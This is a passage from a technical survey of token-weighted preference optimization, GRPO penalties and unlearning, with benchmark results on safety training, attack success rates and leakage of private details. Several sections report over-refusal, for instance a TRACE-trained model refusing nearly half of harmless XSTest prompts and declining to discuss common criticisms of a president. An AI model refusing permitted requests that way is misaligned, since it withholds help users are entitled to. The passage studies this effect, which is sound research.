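Two controls at $\beta=0.002$ separate the effect of choosing which tokens to penalize from the effect of a weaker overall penalty. The model averaged 45.73 when every rejected token had a weight of 0.489, the mean of GAW-PO's weights, and 44.46 when the weights were random values between 0 and 1. Roughly halving the penalty therefore prevented most of DPO's collapse without any information about individual tokens.

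Choosing the tokens added 2.09 points to the average score, and more than half of that came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.35 compared with 62.40 for uniform weights. This gain almost disappeared when Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset average with the centres of two clusters of chosen gradients, which scored 63.01, but four or eight clusters scored about 75.6.

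Computing the scores took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse the scores. A developer could first try a uniform weight of about one half, which requires no extra compute.

These benchmarks measure capability. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test whether the model refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones, which matters because GAW-PO also weakens the penalty on harmful text.

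### Weights from models, probabilities and matching tokens

Other methods weight tokens without computing a separate gradient for each one. TIS-DPO uses two contrasting models, and *ConfPO* uses the probability that the model being trained gives each token. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO; Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar tokens in the other response.

| Method | What the score measures | Weight on a rejected token | Extra work |
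|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | Agreement with the gradients of chosen responses | 0.27 to 0.73 | About one and a half training runs |
| TIS-DPO | Difference in probability between a "good" and a "bad" model | 0.22 to 1.65 | Two more trained models in its best version |
| ConfPO | How improbable the token is | Kept or dropped | None |
| AAO | Similarity to tokens in the other response | 0 to somewhat above 1 | Token matching and a small network |

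For a rejected token, TIS-DPO computes

$$v_t=\exp\Big(-\operatorname{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi^-(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big),$$

where $\pi^+$ is a model that leans towards good responses, $\pi^-$ is one that leans towards bad ones, and the clamp cuts off values outside the stated range. For chosen tokens the formula has no minus sign, so their weights run from 0.61 to 4.48.

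Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways and tested the results on harmful prompts, using Llama Guard to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. LLaMA2-7B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with plain DPO gave safe answers 74.4% of the time. Prompting one model to be harmless or harmful raised this only to 75.9%. Fine-tuning two models separately on the chosen and rejected responses raised it to 89.6%, and training one model with DPO and another with DPO on swapped pairs raised it to 96.7%.

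The rate was 74.9% when every weight was 1, so the weights made a difference. However, they also strengthened the reward for some chosen tokens more than fourfold, and no test separates the effect of this from the effect of the more selective penalty. Helpfulness scores on ordinary instructions barely changed, which rules out a model that refuses everything. Liu and colleagues did not test harmless requests that look dangerous, so over-refusal could still have increased.

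Random weights, which Liu and colleagues report drawing from the range −0.5 to 1.5, cut the safe share to 21%. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the weights were negative, which would reward rejected tokens and penalize chosen ones. This control is therefore much harsher than the random weights in the GAW-PO experiment.

The prompted models give poor weights when the training data differ from what the model would write itself. On pairs the model generated itself, though, the prompted version raised the share of safe responses from DPO's 49.8% to 68.3%. The trained models can go wrong because they learn anything that distinguishes the two sets of responses. If rejected answers usually begin with "Here is" and chosen ones with an apology, the "bad" model will favour "Here is". TIS-DPO could then penalize that harmless opening more heavily than DPO does.

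ConfPO drops from the loss every token in the chosen and rejected responses whose probability is above the average for its response. It builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. About 40% of tokens remained in the loss at the start of training. Because ConfPO divides by the number of remaining tokens, each of them counts about 2.5 times as much as in SimPO at the same $\beta$.

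On AlpacaEval 2, ConfPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Mistral base model from SimPO's 27.1% to 28.9%. Keeping the same share of tokens but choosing them at random lowered it to 23.3%. The gain on an instruction-tuned Llama model was only 0.3 points. Applying ConfPO's token selection to plain DPO raised the Mistral model's win rate from 18.1% to 23.3%. The researchers did not test safety.

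ConfPO can select the wrong tokens when a rejected response contains private information, because it drops tokens whose probability is above the response's average. With the figures assumed for the leaked profile, a model that hasn't memorized the address gives the address tokens a probability of 0.3, below the average of 0.84, so they stay in the loss. If the model has memorized the address, those tokens are at 0.95, above the average of 0.905, so ConfPO drops them and penalizes only the less predictable benign words. The selection also concentrates the penalty on improbable tokens, where the squeezing effect is strongest.

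AAO compares tokens by their input embeddings, the vectors that represent them before the model has read any context. For each token, it finds the most similar token in the other response and scales that similarity from 0 to 1 to give $S$. A token with a close match gets the weight $(1-S)^2$, which is zero if the two tokens are identical. A token with no close match gets $1+S$, and those in between get 1. The printed formula for $S$ always gives 1, because it rescales each token's similarities separately and then takes the largest. The accompanying text describes rescaling over all pairs of tokens, which avoids the problem.

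AAO outperformed DPO by up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its training also includes a term that raises the chosen response's probability, so the gains may not come entirely from the weights. In Dutulescu and colleagues' comparison, AAO averaged 40.52, below DPO. They used fixed thresholds to separate the three groups of tokens, whereas AAO normally learns those thresholds.

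Matching tokens without context can leave harmful text unpenalized, as Dutulescu and colleagues point out. In their arithmetic example, AAO would treat a wrong "2" as shared because a correct "2" appears elsewhere in the chosen response. Similarly, the digits of a house number could go unpenalized because they also appear in a publication date. And if the chosen response is a refusal, most of the public facts in the rejected response have no match, so AAO wouldn't protect them from the penalty.

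### Weighting the refusal in W-DOOR

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) weights the chosen response instead of the rejected one. Its method, DOOR, replaces DPO with two losses. One trains the model to refuse, often after showing it the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The other uses negative preference optimization to penalize the harmful answer, with a penalty that fades as the answer becomes less likely.

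W-DOOR adds a weight to each refusal token:

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}\right)^{1/5},$$

where $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ is a model that DPO has already trained. Words such as "cannot", which DPO makes more likely, get extra weight. The harmful answer has no such weights, so its benign content still receives a direct penalty.

That penalty can even last longer than in DOOR, because W-DOOR calculates it separately for each token. Suppose every token in a 200-token answer has lost a tenth of its probability. The probability of the whole answer is then less than a billionth of what it was, and DOOR's penalty depends on that probability, so it has almost vanished. In W-DOOR, each token still gets 97% of its initial penalty.

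Zhao and colleagues trained chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The Alpaca examples accounted for four fifths of the loss. The table gives the Llama results as percentages.

| Measurement | Before | Refusal training only | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer | 54.7 | 7.1 | 21.0 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
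| Success of attacks with optimized suffixes | 30.7 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Success of multi-turn attacks | 52.1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 48.9 | 44.7 |
| XSTest prompts refused | 40.9 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Accuracy on HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 57.7 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 57.3 |

DOOR adds a penalty to the same refusal training, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the penalty's effect on over-refusal. The penalty raised the refusal rate on XSTest only slightly, by 1.1 percentage points for Llama and 0.7 for Gemma, or about four and two of the 350 prompts. The ordinary examples may have limited the side effects, and DOOR's penalty, negative preference optimization, is gentler than some others, so the result may not apply to DPO.

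W-DOOR raised XSTest refusals more, from 40.7% to 44.0% in both models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model learned to refuse after harmless openings, because a harmful answer cut off after a few tokens may not yet contain anything harmful. For example, the model might learn to refuse after "Here is a profile of". The separate penalty on each token could also contribute, since W-DOOR changes both parts of the loss.

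The XSTest rates are more useful for comparing these methods than for estimating how often they over-refuse. Zhao and colleagues report using 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so some of the refusals they counted may have been appropriate.

W-DOOR also made the later parts of harmful answers less likely than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its lower weights on ordinary words in refusals. Rewarding a word in the refusal can cancel some of the penalty on the same word in the harmful answer. But a penalty that fades more slowly would also explain the result.

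On HellaSwag, W-DOOR almost preserved Llama's original accuracy. Gemma lost more, falling from 53.6% to 50.7% with W-DOOR and to 47.8% with DPO.

### Penalizing a few positions in TRACE

W-DOOR only modestly improved Llama's resistance to attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Li and colleagues' method, TRACE, aims to make models resist such attacks after training on single requests. It weights refusal tokens by comparing the original model with a copy that no longer tends to refuse. Each token also gets credit for the refusal wording that follows it, so the "I" in "I cannot help" shares the credit for "cannot".

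At each training step, TRACE penalizes at most ten token positions in the rejected response. It picks those where the token's log-probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rule doesn't identify harmful text. At the first step, no log-probabilities have changed, so all the positions tie. In the leaked profile, all ten penalized tokens could belong to public facts.

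TRACE also directs part of the penalty at the ten most likely tokens at each of these positions, to keep the model from simply switching to another harmful word. Half of the penalty's target is the rejected token. The other half covers that token and the likely ones, in proportion to their probabilities. If these tokens have a combined probability of $P$, the score of an alternative with probability $p_v$ changes in proportion to

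$$p_v\Big(1-\frac{1}{2P}\Big).$$

An ordinary penalty changes it in proportion to $p_v$. TRACE therefore pushes the alternatives down only when $P$ is below one half, which means the model is very unsure what comes next. Some of the alternatives it pushes down may be harmless. When $P$ is close to 1, TRACE gives the same push as an ordinary penalty at half the strength.

Li and colleagues tested five models against seven kinds of multi-turn attack. On average, the attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time against TRACE and 51.9% against the best competing method for each model. For the two largest models, the "W-DOOR" baseline used constant weights and no ordinary training examples, unlike the method Zhao and colleagues designed.

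The Llama-3.1-8B results suggest that the weighted refusal loss matters most. Average attack success was 27.1% with the full method and 50.4% without this loss. It was 34.9% with no penalty on rejected responses and 38.7% with a penalty on the whole rejected response. Penalizing the whole response was thus worse than no penalty, although penalizing a few positions helped. But the whole-response version also used a different loss formula, and Li and colleagues chose their settings on the same benchmarks. Attack success also rose to 46.6% when the limits on selected positions and alternatives were both raised to 20.

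TRACE lowered accuracy on HellaSwag and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most 1.23 points on any model. Both tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they can't detect refusals. Li and colleagues therefore also measured refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, but only for Llama-3.1-8B. The TRACE rows differ in $\xi$, the radius of a term that penalizes large gradients. TRACE uses this term in place of ordinary training examples.

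| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Average multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 59.9% |
| Refusal training only | 11.2% | 60.3% |
| DPO | 10.2% | 58.9% |
| DOOR | 5.4% | 61.3% |
| W-DOOR | 11.8% | 59.3% |
| TRACE, $\xi=0.01$ | 12.2% | 31.3% |
| TRACE, $\xi=0.05$ (default) | 17.2% | 27.1% |
| TRACE, $\xi=0.2$ | 47.5% | 23.6% |

At the smallest radius, TRACE refused about as many harmless prompts as W-DOOR and was far more resistant to attacks. Increasing the radius to 0.2 prevented relatively few more attacks but made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts. In one conversation, the model refused to discuss common criticisms of a president, calling them illegal or harmful.

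The table can't show whether TRACE's penalty caused these refusals, because Li and colleagues did not run XSTest on the version without it. DOOR refused fewer harmless prompts than refusal training alone, even though it adds a penalty. But DOOR also trained on 400 ordinary examples, which could explain the difference.

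## Sparing correct steps in reinforcement learning

In preference training, the rejected responses usually exist before training starts, whereas in GRPO the model writes them as it learns. A capable model's wrong answers often contain correct steps, and GRPO penalizes those steps as heavily as the mistake. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions that a model had written while training on mathematics. They found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and that on average these correct steps made up 34% of the steps.

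### What one update does to correct answers

Deng and colleagues tested whether this penalty also holds back the correct answers to the same question. They had three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters write eight answers to each mathematics question, and kept the questions that had both correct and wrong answers. For each question they started from the original parameters $\theta$, made a single GRPO update to get $\theta'$, and computed the average change in the log-likelihood of the $N^+$ correct answers:

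$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\big[\log\pi_{\theta'}(y_i^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x)\big].$$

They then repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero, which removes the penalties and keeps the rewards.

With the full update, many correct answers gained very little likelihood. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a large share of correct answers became less likely, although the update was supposed to reinforce them. Without the penalties, many of the answers that had gained least gained several times as much. Deng and colleagues use the term *lazy likelihood displacement* when the likelihood of a correct answer falls, or rises by no more than a small amount. The term is broader than likelihood displacement, which requires a fall.

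Penalties didn't always hold correct answers back. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, some correct answers gained more with the penalties than without them.

The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right. One wrong answer reached the correct result but didn't present it in the required format. In another, the DeepSeek model correctly calculated that a redesigned lock would allow 770 more combinations, then kept rechecking until it reached the length limit. The checker gave both answers zero, so the update made every step of a correct derivation less likely.

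The penalty for a wrong answer depends on how many other answers in its group are correct. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each wrong answer gets the advantage $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight, this is −0.38 when seven answers are wrong and −2.65 when only one is. The penalty per token is therefore heaviest when a model that usually succeeds makes an occasional mistake, and most of the steps in such an answer may well be sound.

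### Scoring the tokens of a wrong answer

One test question asks how many numbers are both a prime below 30 and an odd number above zero. The correct count is nine. A wrong answer lists all ten primes, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it omits 29 from the overlap and counts eight. The correct answer uses the same steps in similar words, so penalizing the whole wrong answer also discourages the correct one.

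Deng and colleagues' remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), estimates how much the penalty on each token would hurt the correct answers. Let $h$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts a token. Let $d$ be the prediction error, a vector with one entry per vocabulary token: 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for the rest, minus the probabilities the model gave them. The score of token $t$ in a wrong answer is

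$$s_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\sum_{k}\langle d_{i,k},d_t\rangle\,\langle h_{i,k},h_t\rangle,$$

where $k$ runs over the positions in correct answer $i$.

The factor with the hidden embeddings is large when the two contexts are similar. The factor with the prediction errors depends on whether the answers agree on what comes next. Suppose that after "19, 23" the model continues the list with probability 0.7 and closes it with probability 0.3. The correct answer continues the list, so its error is (0.3, −0.3). The wrong answer closes it, so its error is (−0.7, 0.7). The inner product is −0.42, which means that penalizing the early close helps the correct answer. If both answers use the same word and the model gives it probability 0.9, the inner product is +0.02, and the penalty slightly harms the correct answer. These probabilities are invented, but words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" did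 get high scores in the real example.

Unlike the CHES score, NTHR uses both factors. Their product is the inner product of the tokens' gradients in the output layer, which makes NTHR a cheaper relative of the gradient comparison in GAW-PO. At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. It scores every token of every wrong answer against the correct answers in the group.
2. It scores the tokens of each correct answer in the same way and averages them. The lowest of these averages, times a scale factor that is normally 1, becomes the threshold.
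3. It multiplies the advantage of each wrong-answer token above the threshold by $\eta=2\,|p-0.5|$. The other tokens keep their full penalty.

The extra computation took 22 of the 522 seconds per training step for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, because GRPO already runs the model over these answers.

When half the group is correct, $\eta$ is zero and the high-scoring tokens get no penalty. When seven of eight answers are correct, $\eta$ is 0.75, which only slightly reduces the penalty on the single wrong answer, the heaviest penalty of all.

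Deng and colleagues repeated the one-update test with $\eta$ set to zero throughout. On every question, the correct answers gained more than under plain GRPO. Lifting the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave only modest gains, so the choice of tokens matters. But the test favours NTHR, because the score estimates the quantity that the test measures. The theory behind the score also assumes that the answers in a group begin with different tokens, but both answers to the question about primes begin with "To determine".

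### Whether the models solved more problems

A better likelihood for known correct answers is only useful if the model then solves new problems. Deng and colleagues trained several models on the MATH dataset and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. For two of the models they also varied the penalty:

| Penalty on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty (GRPO) | 41.14 | 33.88 |
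| No penalty | 39.84 | not tested |
| Every token multiplied by $\eta$ | 40.00 | not tested |
| NTHR, $\eta=2\lvert p-0.5\rvert$ | 41.94 | 36.30 |
| NTHR, $\eta=1-p$ | 42.66 | 34.68 |
| NTHR, $\eta=p$ | 40.60 | 36.54 |

Weakening the penalty on every token did almost as much harm as removing it. In the GAW-PO experiments, by contrast, roughly halving the penalty on every token prevented most of DPO's collapse. Here the penalty seems useful on most tokens and harmful on some.

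The differences are small, though, and the averages count each benchmark equally, however few problems it has. With NTHR, Qwen2.5-3B solved five more of the 40 problems in AMC, a set from American school competitions, but its average on the other four benchmarks hardly changed, from 33.6 to 33.5. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solving one more of the 30 problems from another competition, AIME, accounts for most of the gain over GRPO, and solving one fewer accounts for half of the loss when there was no penalty. For this model, the choice of $\eta$ mattered more than the choice between GRPO and NTHR. More encouragingly, NTHR with its default settings beat GRPO on average for every model, including gains of 0.9 and 1.5 points for two smaller instruction-tuned models.

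Wang and colleagues found that penalties in GRPO mostly offset the effect of the rewards, and they used this finding to adjust the penalty's strength during training. One of their rules strengthens the penalty as more groups contain only successful responses, to keep the model exploring. Their adjusted versions of GRPO beat the standard one on two tool-use tasks and on mathematics, averaged over three runs. The best overall strength can therefore be higher or lower than the default.

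Instead of scoring tokens, Liu, Yu and colleagues use a process reward model, which judges reasoning step by step, to find the first wrong step. They give the correct steps before it a partial reward and penalize the rest of the response. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the correct steps could still end up with a negative advantage, so for stronger models the researchers keep that advantage from falling below zero. Their method solved more problems than GRPO on several mathematics benchmarks. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) looks for the point of divergence in the model's hidden states.

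To show that the correct openings are worth keeping, Liu, Yu and colleagues had the model attempt each of 30 competition questions 32 times. On eight questions, every attempt failed, but at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded. However, they sampled 32 continuations from each opening, so a question with 32 failed attempts could get up to about a thousand more tries, which weakens this evidence.

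### Collapse in search agents

The one-update test can't show whether the damage builds up over a training run, but in search agents it appears to. These models write a search query, read the documents returned, and repeat until they can answer the question. GRPO training of these agents often collapses, with the reward dropping to zero and the model writing nonsense.

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the likelihood of correct responses through such a run. It stayed flat at first, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120, while the reward rose throughout. After step 120, the likelihood fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed. They also repeated the one-update test at different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, an update lowered the likelihood of the correct responses on more than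 half of the questions.

The penalized responses increasingly began with a good search. By training step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a query in a correct response. The likelihood of first queries also fell faster than that of second queries. So as the model gets better at the first step, more of the penalty falls on correct work. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with a similar measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, 44% of the penalized search steps retrieved only documents that correct responses had also retrieved.

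The remedy of Deng, Li and colleagues, LLDS, leaves the penalty alone and protects the responses that should not lose likelihood. Let $\delta_t$ be the drop in a token's log-probability since the model sampled the response. For each action $a$, meaning one query or answer with its reasoning, LLDS adds the loss

$$\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_{t\in a}\delta_t>0\Big]\,\sum_{t\in a}\max(0,\delta_t),$$

averaged over tokens and multiplied by a weight. It acts only if the action as a whole has become less likely, and then only on the tokens that fell. It covers every response whose advantage is zero or positive.

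Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models tested, and LLDS prevented the collapse each time. On one model, an LLDS weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a weight of 0.2 kept training stable for at least 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, best checkpoint before collapse | GRPO with LLDS |
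|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

A variant that protects the final answer less, to encourage more searching, brought Qwen2.5-3B to 44.0%.

The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper by another group. When Wu and colleagues trained models with both methods themselves, LLDS had a smaller advantage. On Qwen2.5-7B, LLDS scored 54.7 and GRPO 49.2, a relative gain of 11%, compared with 37% in the original study. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because Wu and colleagues used different training data and a more lenient score that gives credit for partly correct answers. LLDS again prevented collapse on Qwen2.5-7B and on a Llama model, but it produced no usable model from Qwen2.5-3B.

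Wu and colleagues' method weakens the penalty on a search step in proportion to the share of its documents that correct responses also found. It also strengthens the rewards for final answers until they match the penalties. Advantages in a group add up to zero across responses, but not necessarily across tokens, and they found that the penalties outweighed the rewards for almost all of training. Finally, they moved the marker that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt. Correct and wrong responses both contain this marker, and rewarding it in some while penalizing it in others had made its probability fluctuate. The method scored 56.7 on Qwen2.5-7B and didn't collapse on any of the three models.

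Displacement probably contributes to the collapse, since it precedes the collapse and protecting likelihood usually prevents it. But LLDS also restrains the model in general, which could stabilize training whatever the cause. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, also penalizes poor responses and is comparatively stable on the same task, so a negative gradient alone is not enough to cause a collapse. Other researchers have blamed small mismatches between the software that generates the responses and the software that trains on them.

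### GRPO for safety

None of the safety studies cited here measures whether penalizing unsafe responses holds back the likelihood of safe ones. Chen and colleagues, whose study examines GRPO for safety most directly, looked at a different failure, in which every response in a group is unsafe and GRPO penalizes none of them. If the model answers a harmful prompt safely with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

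$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

When a model answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, only about a third of eight-response groups contain both safe and unsafe responses. Nearly all the others are entirely unsafe.

In such a group, the only remaining influences on training are the pull towards the reference model and, in Chen and colleagues' setup, a bonus for varied output. They prove that if the two have equal weight and only unsafe responses are within reach, the best solution is to take the square root of each response's reference probability and rescale the results to sum to 1. Two unsafe responses with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would move to about 0.67 and 0.33. In their GRPO runs, unsafe responses to difficult prompts became more varied but remained common.

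Their results also bear on over-refusal. The table shows percentages for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Beacon is Chen and colleagues' own method.

| Training | Harmful responses on HarmBench | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 0.4 |
| Supervised training on direct refusals | 32.4 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Beacon | 20.9 | 0.4 |

GRPO made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts, which fits the idea that the effect of penalizing compliant answers spreads to them. But supervised training on refusals, which involves no penalty, made it refuse twice as many. The effect of GRPO also varied greatly between models. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-4B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts, the same as before, and Qwen3-8B refused 2.0%.

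Beacon reduced over-refusal without making the penalty more selective within a response. It drops the quarter of responses whose advantages contrast least and trains the model to imitate a safe reference response to each harmful prompt. On harmless prompts, the reward also counts helpfulness and honesty, and an extra term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In tests on Qwen3-8B, adding the safe references to the filter raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%, and adding the two measures for harmless prompts cut it to 1.2%. Because imitation rewards safe responses, the rise to 14.4% is further evidence that over-refusal can grow without a stronger penalty.

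### From mathematics to safety

The algebra behind NTHR isn't specific to mathematics. If a group contains safe and leaking profiles that share public facts, penalizing those facts in the leaking profiles should hold down the likelihood of the safe ones, as penalizing shared steps does to correct solutions in mathematics. The one-update test also applies here, because it needs only a group of responses and a label for each. A developer could run it on a few dozen prompts before choosing a remedy.

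The remedies depend more on accurate labels. In mathematics, a checker compares the final result with a known answer and is rarely wrong, apart from cases like the misformatted answer. For safety, Chen and colleagues had to rely on a reward model's scores. If the reward model misses the address in one of eight profiles and labels that profile safe, NTHR will match the address tokens in the other leaking profiles against it and may weaken the penalty on the text that training should remove.

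LLDS has a similar problem even when every label is right. It protects responses with an advantage of zero. When all eight profiles in a group leak the address, every advantage is zero, so LLDS would resist any fall in the likelihood of all eight. This would happen often on the harmful prompts for which Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups were entirely unsafe. Developers should therefore protect only responses that a judge has rated safe.

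NTHR also needs correct answers that resemble the wrong ones. Mathematics usually meets this condition because different solutions to a problem share many steps. If the safe responses to a request are all refusals, however, NTHR has the same weakness as GAW-PO and may not spare the public facts in a profile that leaks private information. It would work better on prompts where the model sometimes gives a safe, useful answer.

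Splitting a response at the first error suits safety training less well than it suits proofs. A mistake in a proof usually undermines everything that follows, but the public facts after an address are as harmless as those before it. If the address comes after 120 of the 180 facts, the method spares those 120 but still penalizes the other 60. It also rewards the opening of the response, even if it agrees to a request the model should have refused.

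Wrongly weakening a penalty also does more harm in safety training than in mathematics. A model trained on mathematics gets a few more problems wrong, which shows up on the benchmark, but a safety-trained model may go on leaking addresses in cases that the test prompts don't cover.

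## Unlearning a fact without unlearning the sentence around it

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, penalizes the text in a *forget set*, examples the model should unlearn. It has no chosen response to offset the penalty on benign text in those examples. Developers usually also train the model normally on a *retain set*, examples on which it should behave as before. But the retain set rarely contains the same sentences as the forget set, so it protects their wording only indirectly.

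Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because its updates are largest on text the model has already unlearned. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model's general performance quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish. Its forgetting score also improved only briefly, because TOFU compares the model with one that never saw the forget set, and that model doesn't write gibberish.

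### A penalty that fades

Zhang and colleagues took the DPO loss and dropped the chosen response. The result is negative preference optimization, or NPO:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

To find its gradient, let $u=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss on one example is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta u})$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $2e^{\beta u}/(1+e^{\beta u})$. The gradient of $u$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, because the reference model is frozen. So

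$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}.$$

The NPO update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $W$, which starts at 1 and approaches zero as the response becomes less likely. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

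Suppose that each unit of training at full strength lowers the response's log-probability by 1. After 100 units, gradient ascent lowers it by 100, while NPO with $\beta=0.1$ lowers it by about 29. After 1,000 units, the drops are 1,000 and about 53. Zhang and colleagues show in theory that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. With added training on the retain set, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of the TOFU dataset, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

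But $W$ is a single number for the whole response, so it shrinks the penalty on a name and on the surrounding grammar by the same factor. As in plain DPO, the penalty can also fade before the address has become any less likely. In the earlier example, where each of the profile's 180 benign tokens loses 0.1 of log-probability, $W$ falls to 0.28 with $\beta=0.1$ and almost to zero with $\beta=0.5$.

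*Simplicity Prevails* criticizes the reference model instead. At the start, $W$ is 1 for every text, however well the model knows it, so the weight does little smoothing early on. The paper's variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and averages the log-probability over the response's length.

NPO is still a common baseline, but newer methods have overtaken it. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tuned each method separately and used a judge model to grade the answers. Their forgetting score is the percentage drop in grade on forget-set questions after unlearning, based on the most revealing answer across several rewordings. Retain damage is the percentage drop in grade on retain-set questions. The table gives results for a tenth of TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, and for ten real public figures from the RWKU benchmark with Phi-3-Mini. Every method also included training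 on retained data.

| Method | TOFU: forgetting | TOFU: retain damage | RWKU: forgetting | RWKU: retain damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 39.7 | 17.3 | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | not tested | not tested |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the forget set instead of penalizing its text. Earlier studies ranked it below several relatives of NPO, and Yüce and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. Their own method, ATWU, learns a weight for each token. On RWKU, NPO forgot much less than gradient ascent and did slightly more damage, so a fading penalty alone doesn't guarantee a better trade-off.

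### Comparing two models, or asking a third

One way to find the words that carry a fact is to compare a model that knows it with one that doesn't. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, call their version Selective Unlearning, or SU. One assistant model learns from all the data and another from the retain set only. SU selects token $t_i$ if their probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold:

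$$\big|p^{\text{full}}(t_i\mid t_{<i})-p^{\text{retain}}(t_i\mid t_{<i})\big|>\gamma.$$

Both assistants should predict grammar about equally well, but only the first has learned the fact. They can be language models or n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short sequences and need only about 20 megabytes. SU applies gradient ascent to each selected token and the two tokens on either side to catch the whole phrase, though the printed algorithm seems to drop the two later tokens unless they also meet the selection criterion.

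SU and gradient ascent with retain training both removed nearly all overlap with the forgotten answers on a tenth of TOFU. They differed in the truth ratio, which measures how strongly a model favours correct answers over wrong ones.

| Training | Retain set | World facts | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
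| SU, n-gram assistants | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SU, language-model assistants | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

SU protected the retain set better but scored lower than unselective training on the other two sets. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, it raised the score for retained knowledge only from 0.17 to 0.20, well below the 0.55 measured before unlearning. It raised MMLU accuracy from 21% to 26%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

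Wan and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then 0.9 on TOFU, and settled on 0.8 or 0.9. The choice mattered more for the long news articles than for TOFU's short answers. In the last row of the table, one assistant learned from all the data and the other from the forget set, and the rule selects tokens on which they differ by less than 0.9. Both assistants know the facts to be forgotten, so nearly every token should qualify, and the row probably shows very little about selection.

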